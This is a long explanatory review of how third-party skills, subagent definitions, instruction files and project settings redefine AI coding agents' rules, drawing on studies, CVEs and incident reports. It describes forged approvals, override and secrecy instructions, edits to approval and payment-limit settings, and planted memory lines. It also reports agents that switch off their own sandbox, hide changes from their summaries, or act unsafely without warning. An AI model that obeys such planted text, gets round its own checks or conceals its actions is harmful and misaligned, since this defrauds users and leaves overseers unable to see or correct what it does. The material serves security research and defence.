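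They then switched on automatic review by a second model, similar to Claude Code's auto mode. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that the user had explicitly approved it. The user had given no approval. The reviewer had mistaken the main agent's words, which appeared in a user message, for the user's consent.

The full study covered six coding harnesses and 13 attack objectives, such as stealing a service key, deleting an application's database or adding a login for the attacker. In each test, the user asked for help setting up a harmless to-do application, and the attacker controlled only the project's ordinary files. He and colleagues first tried three known injection techniques, which leave the hostile text at tool level, for comparison. The table shows the results with automatic review switched off.

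| Harness and model | Objectives reached by the best known technique | Success per attempt through a subagent | Objectives reached when a subagent's definition openly stated the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 0 of 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 7 of 13 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 8 of 13 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 11 of 13 |
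| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 7 of 13 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 13 of 13 |

With up to ten attempts per objective, delegation to a subagent achieved all 13 objectives on every harness. It also achieved all 13 under automatic review on the three harnesses that offer such review (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code), where the older techniques achieved none. Most failures occurred before the injected text gained the authority of a user message. Once the subagent had received the task as a user message, the attack succeeded more than 86 percent of the time in every configuration. In one case, a Claude Code subagent deleted the database, then warned the user about the deletion and asked whether it was intended.

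The last column covers custom subagents, whose definitions arrive at the system-effective level. The researchers installed a definition that openly told the subagent to add harmful code to the application. Claude Code refused for all 13 objectives. It treated the change as unrelated to starting the application but did not identify the instruction as malicious. Automatic review reduced the attack's successes from seven objectives to one on Codex and from eleven to eight on Qwen Code.

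These refusals depended on the model seeing the harm. When the harmful code was in a separate script, the attack reached all 13 objectives on every harness, including Claude Code. The attack first had to get the definition installed, which it did in 46.2 percent of trials on Claude Code under automatic review. The later stage succeeded in 76.5 percent of attempts there. If the two stages are independent, both would succeed about 35 percent of the time.

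The comparison with the older techniques isn't entirely like for like, because He and colleagues used a different approach for Claude Code after finding it more resistant to direct requests. The paired Codex runs are better evidence that rank itself matters, because both used the same request.

The experiments also don't show how often a malicious skill succeeds once an owner has installed it, because He et al. required every attack to start at tool level and excluded skills and subagents that the harness loads automatically. An installed skill's description reaches the system-effective level without any escalation.

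### What hostile definitions contain

Text with high rank gives its author a chance to change the agent's rules. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 157 skills from two public registries, all of which they had confirmed as malicious. This study is separate from the OpenSkillRisk benchmark. Hostile definitions use a few recurring techniques, each of which removes a different protection.

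Many skill authors claim priority over the user or the developer. Liu and colleagues counted 60 instances of text that overrides other instructions and 35 of text that sets safety rules aside. One skill may contain several instances. For example, one that was presented as a tool for keeping AI truthful contained five separate claims of this kind. The counts also depend on the definition used. The same study's table of attack techniques lists only 39 cases of instruction override.

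Third-party text can begin to change an agent's role by claiming priority over other instructions. Guo and colleagues describe a skill for building mobile apps that puts a reply policy ahead of its real workflow. The policy allows the agent only one set reply and forbids it to explain what it is doing. In two other skills, the author recasts the agent as a self-directed entity, and a helper script rewrites the agent's prompt so that the agent serves the author's project and spreads it to other agents.

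Other authors write that someone has already approved an action, as in the sentence about supplier accounts. Liu and colleagues have no separate category for false approvals, so their counts can't show how common these are. A false approval can do a lot of damage. The Codex reviewer had identified the danger and allowed the server only because it concluded that the user had agreed.

An author can also forbid the agent to consult the user (12 instances), demand secrecy (20) or require the agent to work silently (4). If the agent can't ask questions, the user loses that chance to stop an action before it happens, and secrecy makes the action harder to discover later. In another 33 instances, the author used coercive language to pressure the agent into following the other rules.

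The email skill that Liu and colleagues documented combines several of these moves. It is supposed to help an agent send email, but its author also tells the agent to blind-copy an outside address without asking the user's permission or mentioning the copy in the conversation. The agent is already authorized to send email, so it needs no new permission, and the other recipients can't see the extra address. The owner might find it by checking the sent messages, but the agent wouldn't mention it when reporting its work.

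The Slack skill's author bans the tool the agent uses to ask its user questions. Liu and colleagues classed the skill as malicious, but a ban like this could have an innocent reason, for example if the agent runs unattended and nobody would see the question. Even then, the author has no right to make that decision for every owner who installs the skill. The ban can stop the bookkeeping agent from asking about a new account, but it can't remove the 500-euro hold, which the harness enforces.

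Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of attack exists only because an AI agent reads the documentation. They write that a human developer would not carry out an order not to consult the user, but an agent that follows instructions will. A person would distrust whoever wrote such an order. The prediction about agents is too strong, though, because the models that He and colleagues tested often refused hostile text at tool level, and Claude Code sometimes refused it even at a higher level. A false approval in a plausible tone gives a model much less to object to than blatant wording does.

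### How a change outlasts the skill

If the bookkeeping agent's owner notices something odd and uninstalls the tidying skill, that removes the skill's own text but leaves anything the skill has written elsewhere.

A skill can direct the agent to add lines to its instruction and memory files. Li and colleagues explain that these lines also guide later sessions that never use the skill. The agent cannot tell the lines the owner wrote from the lines the skill inserted.

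Suppose a stranger's formatting skill has the agent record, after a tidying job in May, that the owner approves all changes to supplier accounts. A careful model might have questioned this claim when it read it in the skill. But in June the agent finds the claim among its notes on the owner's wishes, with no sign of where it came from.

Copying a line from a skill's body into the instruction file can also give it more authority. In Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode, the line moves from the user level to the system-effective level. In Claude Code and Codex, both places are at the user level, so the line's level stays the same, but it now appears among the owner's rules instead of in a skill about invoices.

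A script can make the same change without involving the model. The code never enters the context window, so the model has no chance to refuse. The new line first reaches the model when the harness next loads the file, and by then it looks like guidance from the owner.

Li and colleagues trace this method to a Snyk report, which advised users to inspect their instruction files after installing skills from untrusted sources. They also cite earlier research in which text planted in an agent's knowledge base redirected its behaviour across many later sessions. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how often attackers use it.

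Owners who inspect a file are most likely to notice an added line if it looks out of place. An added note that the owner has approved something is harder to spot because it resembles what an owner might say, and the owner of a long file may not remember writing every line. If the file is under version control, the owner can at least see when the line appeared, but the agent's memory notes may have no such history.

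Removing a skill from a marketplace is even less effective. Li and colleagues describe a campaign, reported by Zenity Labs, in which the hosting platforms took down the malicious entries within twelve hours of being notified, but copies remained in other repositories, on mirror sites and on the computers of people who had installed them. The skill format has no way to recall an installed copy, so an owner who hears of a removal has to uninstall the skill and then check the instruction files, memory notes and subagent definitions it could have changed.

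## How third-party files change permissions and approval checks

A skill can get around the 500-euro hold if the agent can edit the limit, even though a false sentence in the skill can't lift the hold. Suppose the harness reads the limit from a settings file in the project folder, where the agent keeps the invoices and may edit files. The invoice-tidying skill lists a change to that file as a preparation step, and the agent raises the limit from 500 to 50,000 euros.

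A month later the attacker sends a false invoice for 49,000 euros. The harness checks the amount against the limit and releases the payment, as its developers intended, and its log shows an ordinary payment below the limit. The owner's rule about new accounts might still make the agent ask, but the same skill already includes a claim that account changes are approved. This one payment is about nine times the 5,400 euros the attacker took in a year under the old limit, when each false invoice had to be small.

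The skill only had to mislead the model once, when the agent edited the file. If the owner later switches to a more careful model, the limit is still 50,000 euros. Third parties can get a setting like this changed, or get their own settings applied, by four routes:

- The setting is in a file that the agent can edit, and a third party's text leads the agent to edit it.
- A project comes with its own settings or hooks, and the harness applies them before the user has agreed to trust the project.
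- The user approves a skill once, at installation, and the approval covers far more than the skill declares.
- The user approves something harmless, and its author or an intruder changes it afterwards.

### Settings that the agent can edit

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant in Microsoft's code editors, closely matches the payment limit example. It is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to *GitHub Copilot*, a report of the discovery on the security blog Embrace The Red, Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and it saved the changes to disk immediately. One of the files it could change held a setting that turned off all confirmation prompts. Microsoft considered the setting experimental but included it in the standard version.

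Hidden text in a source file, a web page or a tool's output could lead Copilot to turn off its own approval prompts. The change took effect at once, and Copilot could then run any command on the developer's computer without asking. Embrace The Red demonstrated this by opening the calculator, and then by connecting the computer to a server that could control it remotely. The attack starts as prompt injection and becomes a redefinition of approval checks when Copilot turns the prompts off.

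Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August, though the blog doesn't describe how the fix works. Two other researchers appear to have found the flaw independently, so attackers could probably have found it too. The official record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists no known exploitation. It lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12, although the demonstration used VS Code, a different editor. The record classifies the flaw as command injection, and its summary doesn't mention the approval setting, so someone searching such records for tampering with approvals would probably miss it.

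The confirmation setting was one of several weak points, since Copilot could also add tool servers and edit the file that defines a project's automated tasks. Embrace The Red points out that developers often use several agents on one project and one agent can edit another's configuration. If the bookkeeping agent's owner also ran a coding agent in the same folder, the coding agent could raise the payment limit even if the bookkeeping agent's harness stopped its own model from editing the file.

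Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve each file change before the agent makes it. That would have helped here, but only if the person noticed one changed line in a settings file among many routine edits. Keeping the settings where the agent can't write to them would avoid relying on the person's attention.

Operating systems have long dealt with the same problem. An ordinary program can ask to open a file, but it can't edit the records that determine whether it may. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core part of an operating system that grants or refuses each request. They studied four agents that people run on their own computers and extend with third-party skills: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controls access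 to files has the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so the file controls don't confine an attacker who takes over the text-processing code.

Even products built for security have this weakness. IronClaw's developers made security a main goal, and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protective layer. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of the study because they consider those agents' boundaries more tightly controlled, so their result doesn't show how well Copilot, Codex or Claude Code separates these privileges.

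An agent may also turn off a protection without being told to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test of the browser built into the code editor Cursor, run by Forever Security, a company that sells software for monitoring agents. A web page contained a hidden command, which the user approved with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. This wasn't strictly a redefinition, since no outsider had written a new rule about the sandbox. But as with the payment limit, the agent could change the control that was supposed to restrict it.

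### Project settings that apply before the user agrees

A shared project often includes settings that give everyone working on it the same tools and checks, and outside contributors may have written some of those settings. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. This question protects users only if nothing in the folder takes effect before they answer.

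In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe two flaws that broke this condition. The first, CVE-2025-59536, involved tool servers, which the harness starts by running a command. A project could define its own servers, and Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before starting them. But the project's settings could also declare those servers approved, so the same outsider could supply both the command and its approval.

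The command ran as soon as the user started Claude Code. In the demonstration, a calculator opened on top of the trust question before anyone could read it. An attacker could have run any command this way, with the user's privileges. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. A project's tool servers now can't start until the user approves them, even if the project's settings approve them in advance. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536*, lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version and states that the attack works only if the user starts Claude Code in an untrusted folder.

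The second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's server to an attacker's before the user had answered the trust question. Claude Code sent several requests at that stage, each containing the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to the account and charges usage to it. An attacker could therefore steal the key as soon as the user started Claude Code in the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key also gave access to files that colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

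They reported this flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the folder. The fix is in version 2.0.65, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852*.

A harness can break the same condition without reading any of its own settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw in Claude Code, this one involving Yarn, a program that developers use to install software components. To check which version of Yarn the user had, Claude Code started Yarn, which could then run plugins specified in the project's Yarn configuration before the user had answered the trust question. Harness developers therefore have to consider every program the harness starts in an untrusted folder, and what each one loads.

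Donenfeld and Vanunu had reported another problem in July 2025, which has its own advisory. Once the user agreed to proceed, hooks in a project's settings ran without Claude Code asking again. The prompt mentioned only that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which the researchers took to mean that it would ask again before running anything. Anthropic fixed this in August by making the warning more explicit. When an approval prompt describes an action misleadingly, the user's approval is not real consent to it.

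After these fixes, much depends on how users answer the trust prompt. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in a project the user doesn't trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gave no figures, and his company benefits if people doubt the prompt. But software companies rely on it, and Anthropic and Microsoft both cited it when they declined Forever's reports of flaws in their built-in browsers. Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's.

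Attackers already use project settings to run code. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file in a project presented as a coding challenge. When someone opened the folder in a code editor, the editor read the file, which led to outside code being downloaded and run. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. Security scanners had missed it for several days. A programmer who has agreed to take a coding test has a strong reason to trust the folder, since they may not be able to do the test otherwise.

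### Consent at installation

The tidying skill could change the payment limit even if the harness has no flaws. The owner approved the skill only to tidy invoices, but the harness also lets the agent edit the settings file. This difference between what the owner meant to approve and what the harness allows is called the consent gap.

Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used a skill to run real ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval prompts.

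Earlier add-ons left a smaller gap in permissions and approval checks. Users enabled a ChatGPT plugin for only one conversation at a time, and with MCP the harness can ask the user to confirm each tool call before it runs.

The scripts in a skill pose a risk comparable to the one people already accept when they install software, since an ordinary program can usually read and change all of its user's files. Consent to the written instructions is even less informed, because an owner who reads every line still can't be sure what the agent will do. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill doesn't fix a sequence of actions. The model chooses the tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and the other text in the context window.

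Asking before every action would narrow the gap, but it would also produce many prompts. Users can stop them by choosing not to be asked again, as Schmotz and colleagues did in their test of the PowerPoint skill.

A sandbox restricts what a skill can do, without the user having to approve each action. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. They argue that the sandbox doesn't fully solve the problem because a skill doesn't have to declare what access it needs, so neither the user nor an auditing tool can check whether the restrictions are suitable. The owner of the bookkeeping agent could work out suitable restrictions for the tidying skill, which needs the invoices but not the settings file or the payment tool. This would be much harder for a skill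 that installs and configures software, which may legitimately need to change settings and run commands.

### Changes after consent

Suppose the owner reads the tidying skill, finds nothing wrong and installs it. Its author later publishes an update that raises the payment limit. The owner's approval still applies to the new version unless the harness ties each approval to the exact content the owner reviewed.

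Attackers have already used this method against the software around agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads linked to malicious npm* describes codexui-android, an add-on for controlling Codex remotely. It worked as advertised and reached more than 29,000 downloads a week. About a month after its release, an update added code that stole users' Codex login tokens. One kind of stolen token didn't expire, so the attacker could keep using the account indefinitely.

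The malicious code was only in the package on npm, a public registry from which developers install software, and never in the source code on GitHub. A user who read the GitHub source before each update would have approved different code from what they installed.

An outsider can also make the change. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, a separate agent they hadn't asked for, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline's maintainers then released a clean version, revoked the token and changed how they publish releases.

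The damage was small because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. It was unclear at the time who had published the update, but the researcher Adnan Khan had already found that Cline's use of an agent could expose its publishing tokens. Cline used Claude to sort reports from the public and gave it excessive permissions, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and compromise later releases.

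The Codex add-on and the Cline update show that attackers use this route, but neither changed an agent's rules, so they aren't examples of redefinition. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by NVIDIA's security team in which a malicious software library did change an agent's instructions. While Codex was preparing a simulated project that used the library, the library wrote its own AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary for the developer.

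OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library. The attacker already had code running in the project, and a malicious library could do serious harm without an agent. The agent still seems to add a real risk, because the attack used it to change the developer's own program and hide the change from the human reviewer.

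NVIDIA recommends pinning each library to an exact version, restricting who can change AGENTS.md and monitoring that file for unexpected changes. Pinning prevents an update from making a harmless library malicious, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported an attack that combined a change after consent with settings the agent could edit. Its monitoring software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was aimed at Codex and written to look like ordinary engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how it got there. Forever published its report, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude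 Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox don't ask where to save each file, and adds that BleepingComputer confirmed this part of the attack with a harmless file. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but an instruction file is only text. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. That trust also covers files that arrive later, even from websites the user may not know.

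Forever tested the customer's file on Codex. Codex first added a tool server to its own settings and then installed the package named in the file, whatever task the researchers gave it. These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. Forever reports that Codex ran the planted package in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The figure therefore measures how often Codex followed the file's instructions, not how often the real package did damage.

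Claude Code was harder to mislead, and the researchers wrote a different file for it, with an instruction to change the address where it sends its requests. This is the same setting as in CVE-2026-21852. Anthropic's fix for that flaw blocks requests until the user trusts a folder, but here the agent changed the address itself while working in the folder. Claude Code followed the instruction about half the time. It normally asks a person to approve such a change, and Help Net Security doesn't make clear whether anyone approved it in the tests.

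Once Claude Code used the new address, the researchers captured the user's login token and took over the account. Their server could also answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the harness commands to run with the sandbox turned off. Anthropic's model could then no longer protect the user by recognising malicious instructions, because the attacker had replaced it. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers ran code without waiting for Claude Code to restart.

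These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the two products, because the files and goals were different. Reports also differ on what the 50 percent measures. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change, whereas Mynavi News applies it to running remote code. Neither gives the number of trials, so we can't judge how precise the figures are. Forever sells a defence against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in showing that the attack works.

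Forever also found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. These figures cover only one security company's customers, and only one of those customers is known to have had a malicious file.

Help Net Security quotes no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. Clubic says both companies advise starting agents in the relevant project's folder and keeping approvals and sandboxes on, but Help Net Security attributes very similar advice to Forever's researchers. The researchers argue that the companies have nothing to fix, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This is reasonable for guidance on how to write code. But Codex also followed that file when it changed settings for the whole computer, and OpenAI could prevent this without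 making Codex ignore instruction files.

Deleting the planted file doesn't restore the agent's settings, so Forever advises users to check the settings for servers and addresses they didn't add. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace their login token, because an attacker who has copied the token can keep using the account after the settings are fixed.

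## How common redefinition is and how often it succeeds

The owner of the bookkeeping agent faces two risks, either of which can be high while the other is low. The invoice-tidying skill may contain a false claim about approvals, and the agent may act on that claim. Researchers estimate the first risk, prevalence, by searching public marketplaces for hostile skills. They estimate the second, susceptibility, by giving agents hostile skills in a test environment and counting how often the agents do something unsafe.

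### Malicious skills in two public registries

*Do Not Mention This to the User* provides the most careful count. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for code and adding a language model, GPT-5.2, for instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

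They then ran each candidate several times in an isolated container stocked with fake keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key going to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed these cases independently and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16 percent of the collection. The registries later removed all 157, which gives the verdicts some outside support, although a registry loses little by removing a reported skill.

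Liu and colleagues classify 16 of the 157 malicious skills as agent hijackers, which override the agent's instructions but don't make it download and run outside code. Another eight skills do both. In total, 24 skills override instructions, about 15 percent of the malicious skills and one in 4,100 of all the skills collected. A further 110 run outside code without overriding any instructions, often to steal credentials.

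One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, all from one template and each impersonating a different brand. At least 83 of these run external code, so no more than two can be among the 16 hijackers. Without this publisher, hijackers would make up about a fifth of the malicious skills instead of a tenth.

For prevalence, 24 is the figure to use, because the 39 and 60 instances of instruction override that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere are not numbers of skills. For the 39, they divided each skill's misconduct into separate vulnerabilities, 632 in all, and labelled each one. They don't explain why the other figure is higher, but they may have counted passages of text, several of which could belong to one labelled vulnerability.

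It may still be too narrow, because a false approval could well fall under a separate label that Liu and colleagues call behaviour manipulation. This label covers text that alters the agent's decisions, for instance by suppressing warnings to the user, and they found 119 instances of it. They report that 109 skills had at least one fault in the group that covers both labels and two kinds of excessive privilege. The number of confirmed skills that tamper with the agent's decisions is therefore between 24 and 109, and some of these may not meet the three conditions for redefinition.

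### Why the true number is higher

The test runs lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waits for a certain date or a particular kind of computer would have passed as harmless. To see how much the tests had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged that 93.2 percent contained triggers that the tests had not set off, 1.9 percent needed more than one session to do harm, and the remaining 4.9 percent were legitimate security tools.

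The sample supports the claim that the 157 confirmed malicious skills are a lower bound, but it's poor evidence of how many more there are. Taken at face value, its shares imply more than 3,900 others, about 25 times the confirmed number. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 unconfirmed candidates that had behaved suspiciously were benign tools. That makes more than 300 benign skills in this group alone, whereas the sample implies only about 200 among all 4,130.

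Redefinitions are probably undercounted more than other attacks, because a candidate reached manual review only if it sent out fake credentials, made unexpected network connections, ran disguised code or tried to gain higher privileges. A skill whose only fault is a sentence about supplier accounts would do none of these. Under this procedure, the 16 hijackers must also have shown at least one of these signs.

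Liu and colleagues also treated the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as probably benign. When they later drew 150 of these for a test set, they replaced 12 because two reviewers disagreed about them. This suggests that some of the unflagged skills were not clearly harmless, though it doesn't prove that any were malicious.

The count is also becoming outdated. Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills when they looked again later in 2026, but they did not repeat the verification.

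### Counts from other marketplaces

Guo and colleagues found a much smaller share on ClawHub, another marketplace, where they classed 12 of 703 malicious skills (1.7 percent) as attacks on the agent's role, goals or instructions. Five redirected the agent's goals, three overrode its instructions, two replaced its role, one told it to ignore safety rules, and one put biased or false content into its answers. None of these categories covers changes to hook or settings files, so the count excludes redefinitions that bypass the model.

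Guo and colleagues began with skills that security researchers had already exposed, then added others, including more from the same accounts. Two accounts supplied 569 of the 703 skills. Because the sample wasn't random, the 1.7 percent describes attacks that people had already noticed and can't show what share of ClawHub is malicious.

Guo and colleagues also labelled skills differently from Liu and colleagues, giving each skill only one behaviour. A skill that steals passwords and also overrides instructions may therefore count only as theft, but it would count under both headings in the registry survey. This difference in labelling and the two dominant accounts could explain much of the gap between 1.7 and 15 percent.

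Much higher figures usually include more than deliberate attacks. The security company Snyk reports that 36.82 percent of the skills it scanned had at least one security flaw and 13.4 percent had a critical one, but these flaws include careless mistakes, such as a secret key left in the text. According to Guo and colleagues, 76 of the 3,984 skills in Snyk's scan, or 1.9 percent, had confirmed malicious content. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes scanners that use language models and fixed rules to look for malicious and vulnerable behaviour together, which helps defenders but doesn't give a count of attackers.

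Even 1.9 percent is about twelve times the share in the registry survey. The marketplaces and methods differ, and a single campaign can change the result. Guo and colleagues cite a report by the Chinese security company Antiy that one campaign put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub.

The most recent figures come from Ox Security, a vendor that benefits if companies worry about agent add-ons. Ox examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including ordinary software packages, MCP servers and skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description) in 26 percent of the flagged skills and 22 percent of the flagged MCP servers. Of the flagged skills, 44 percent contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

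These are shares of flagged components, so they can't show how common such skills are without the number of flagged skills. Prompt injection is also a broader category than redefinition. Ox found no flagged skills that run code on installation, but malicious skills may still contain code, because a skill's scripts normally run later, when the agent uses the skill.

Ox also reports that 82 percent of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. If that is typical, attackers more often publish a server that is malicious from the start than make one malicious after users have approved it. Tying an approval to an exact version would then stop only a minority of these attacks.

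### How agents behave with risky skills

A different team, also Liu and colleagues, built OpenSkillRisk from the same two registries. They collected 175,891 English-language skills up to 20 March 2026 and reduced them to 263 using search rules, language models and a final human review. They considered 139 plainly malicious. The other 124 would be acceptable if the user had clearly authorised the risky step.

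For each skill, Liu and colleagues prepared a harmless task that would lead the agent to the risky step but that it could finish safely. The agent worked in a sandbox, where stand-ins for real services recorded what it tried to do. An attempt counted as unsafe even if it had no real effect. They also measured how often the agent told the user about the hidden risk, including when it did so only after acting.

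They tested 13 models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Two of the models ran in two harnesses each, which made 15 combinations of model and harness. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier and include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every agent received the system prompt that puts the user's goal above a skill's instructions. Across all the skills, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 17.11 percent for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.85 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI.

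The table shows the averages by category. The numbers of skills are worked out from the published percentages, which fit the total of 263.

| Category | Skills | Unsafe runs | Runs with a warning | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane hijacking | 13 | 49.74% | 18.97% | 27.55% |
| Authority expansion | 38 | 50.00% | 31.58% | 38.71% |
| Data harvesting (collecting private data) | 27 | 34.57% | 57.04% | 60.95% |
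| External state manipulation (changing remote systems) | 35 | 32.76% | 54.48% | 60.19% |
| Persistence implantation | 24 | 25.00% | 62.78% | 68.35% |
| Outbound exfiltration (sending data out) | 96 | 18.54% | 70.14% | 75.38% |
| Execution bootstrapping (fetching and running extra code) | 30 | 15.78% | 66.22% | 74.15% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the runs in which the agent avoided the unsafe action and the runs in which it warned the user. For control-plane hijacking, 13 skills in 15 combinations make 195 runs. The agents avoided the unsafe action in 98 runs and gave a warning in 37, so the score is

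2 × (98/195) × (37/195) ÷ (98/195 + 37/195) = 0.2755, or 27.55%.

An ordinary average of the two shares would be 34.6 percent. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller share, so the score is low mainly because the agents rarely gave warnings. If we count only unsafe actions, control-plane hijacking is no worse than authority expansion.

Warnings are especially useful against redefinition, even when they come late, because an agent that says nothing will go on applying the new rule. If the bookkeeping agent pays a thief and then reports that a skill told it not to ask about new accounts, that payment may be lost, but the owner can remove the rule before the next one.

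The figure of about 50 percent covers only skills whose main hidden effect is to change how the agent decides. Some redefinitions are classed as persistence implantation instead, where the unsafe share was 25 percent, so the 50 percent figure isn't a success rate for redefinition in general.

### How reliable the 50 percent is

Thirteen skills are a small sample. All 15 combinations used the same skills, so a single skill can move the rate by up to 7.7 percentage points. In the worst case, where every combination reacted to a given skill in the same way, the 95 percent margin of error would be about ±27 points. Liu and colleagues also ran each combination only once per skill, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

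The categories are hard to compare because their attacks differ in how obvious they are. The plainly malicious skills mostly involve sending data out, which agents have learned to treat as suspicious. Within the data harvesting category, agents acted unsafely in 12.8 percent of runs with plainly malicious skills and 54.8 percent of runs with skills whose risk depended on context. Some of the agents' apparent weakness against control-plane hijacking may therefore come from that category's lack of obvious attacks, not from anything special about changing an agent's rules.

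Some of the unsafe actions would have happened without the skill. Liu and colleagues gave three models the same tasks with no skill installed. On the context-dependent tasks, Gemini 3 Flash acted unsafely 25.0 percent of the time without the skill and 47.6 percent with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the shares were 5.6 and 25.8 percent. The skills clearly increased unsafe behavior, but a success rate that includes these background failures overstates the skills' effect. Liu and colleagues don't break this comparison down by category, so we can't subtract the background rate from the 49.74 percent.

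The task design probably raised the success rate too. Liu and colleagues tried each task on an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and revised the task if the run did not bring out the risk. The user's request also usually named the skill. These choices make sense in a test of what agents do at a dangerous step, but in ordinary work an agent might never reach that step.

Other choices had the opposite effect. The system prompt warned every agent that a skill might contain hidden risks, which many owners don't do. The first filter kept only skills with recognisable signs of danger, so the subtlest ones may have been left out of the benchmark. The skills' authors also hadn't adapted them to these models or tasks.

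A language model, again GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, judged whether each run was unsafe and whether the agent had given a warning. Liu and colleagues checked its verdicts by having two other models judge the context-dependent runs of four of the tested models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the original verdicts on unsafe actions 89.0 and 78.5 percent of the time, respectively. They agreed less often on warnings, at 79.8 and 66.8 percent. The 18.97 percent figure is therefore less certain than the 49.74 percent figure, even apart from the small sample.

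The choice of judge can change a model's result considerably. GLM 5.1 acted unsafely in 33.1 percent of context-dependent runs according to the original judge, but in 21.8 percent according to Gemini. Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand and considered the original judge the most reliable. Gemini often gave a verdict without opening the evidence files, which is a good reason to distrust it, but measuring the original judge's accuracy would require human verdicts on a random sample of runs.

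Skill-Inject, a 2026 benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, has 202 test cases based on 23 skills that its makers poisoned by hand, according to Liu and colleagues. Experimenters who insert the hostile text themselves can compare the same skill with and without it, which isolates the effect of the instruction. But attacks written by experimenters may not resemble those that people publish.

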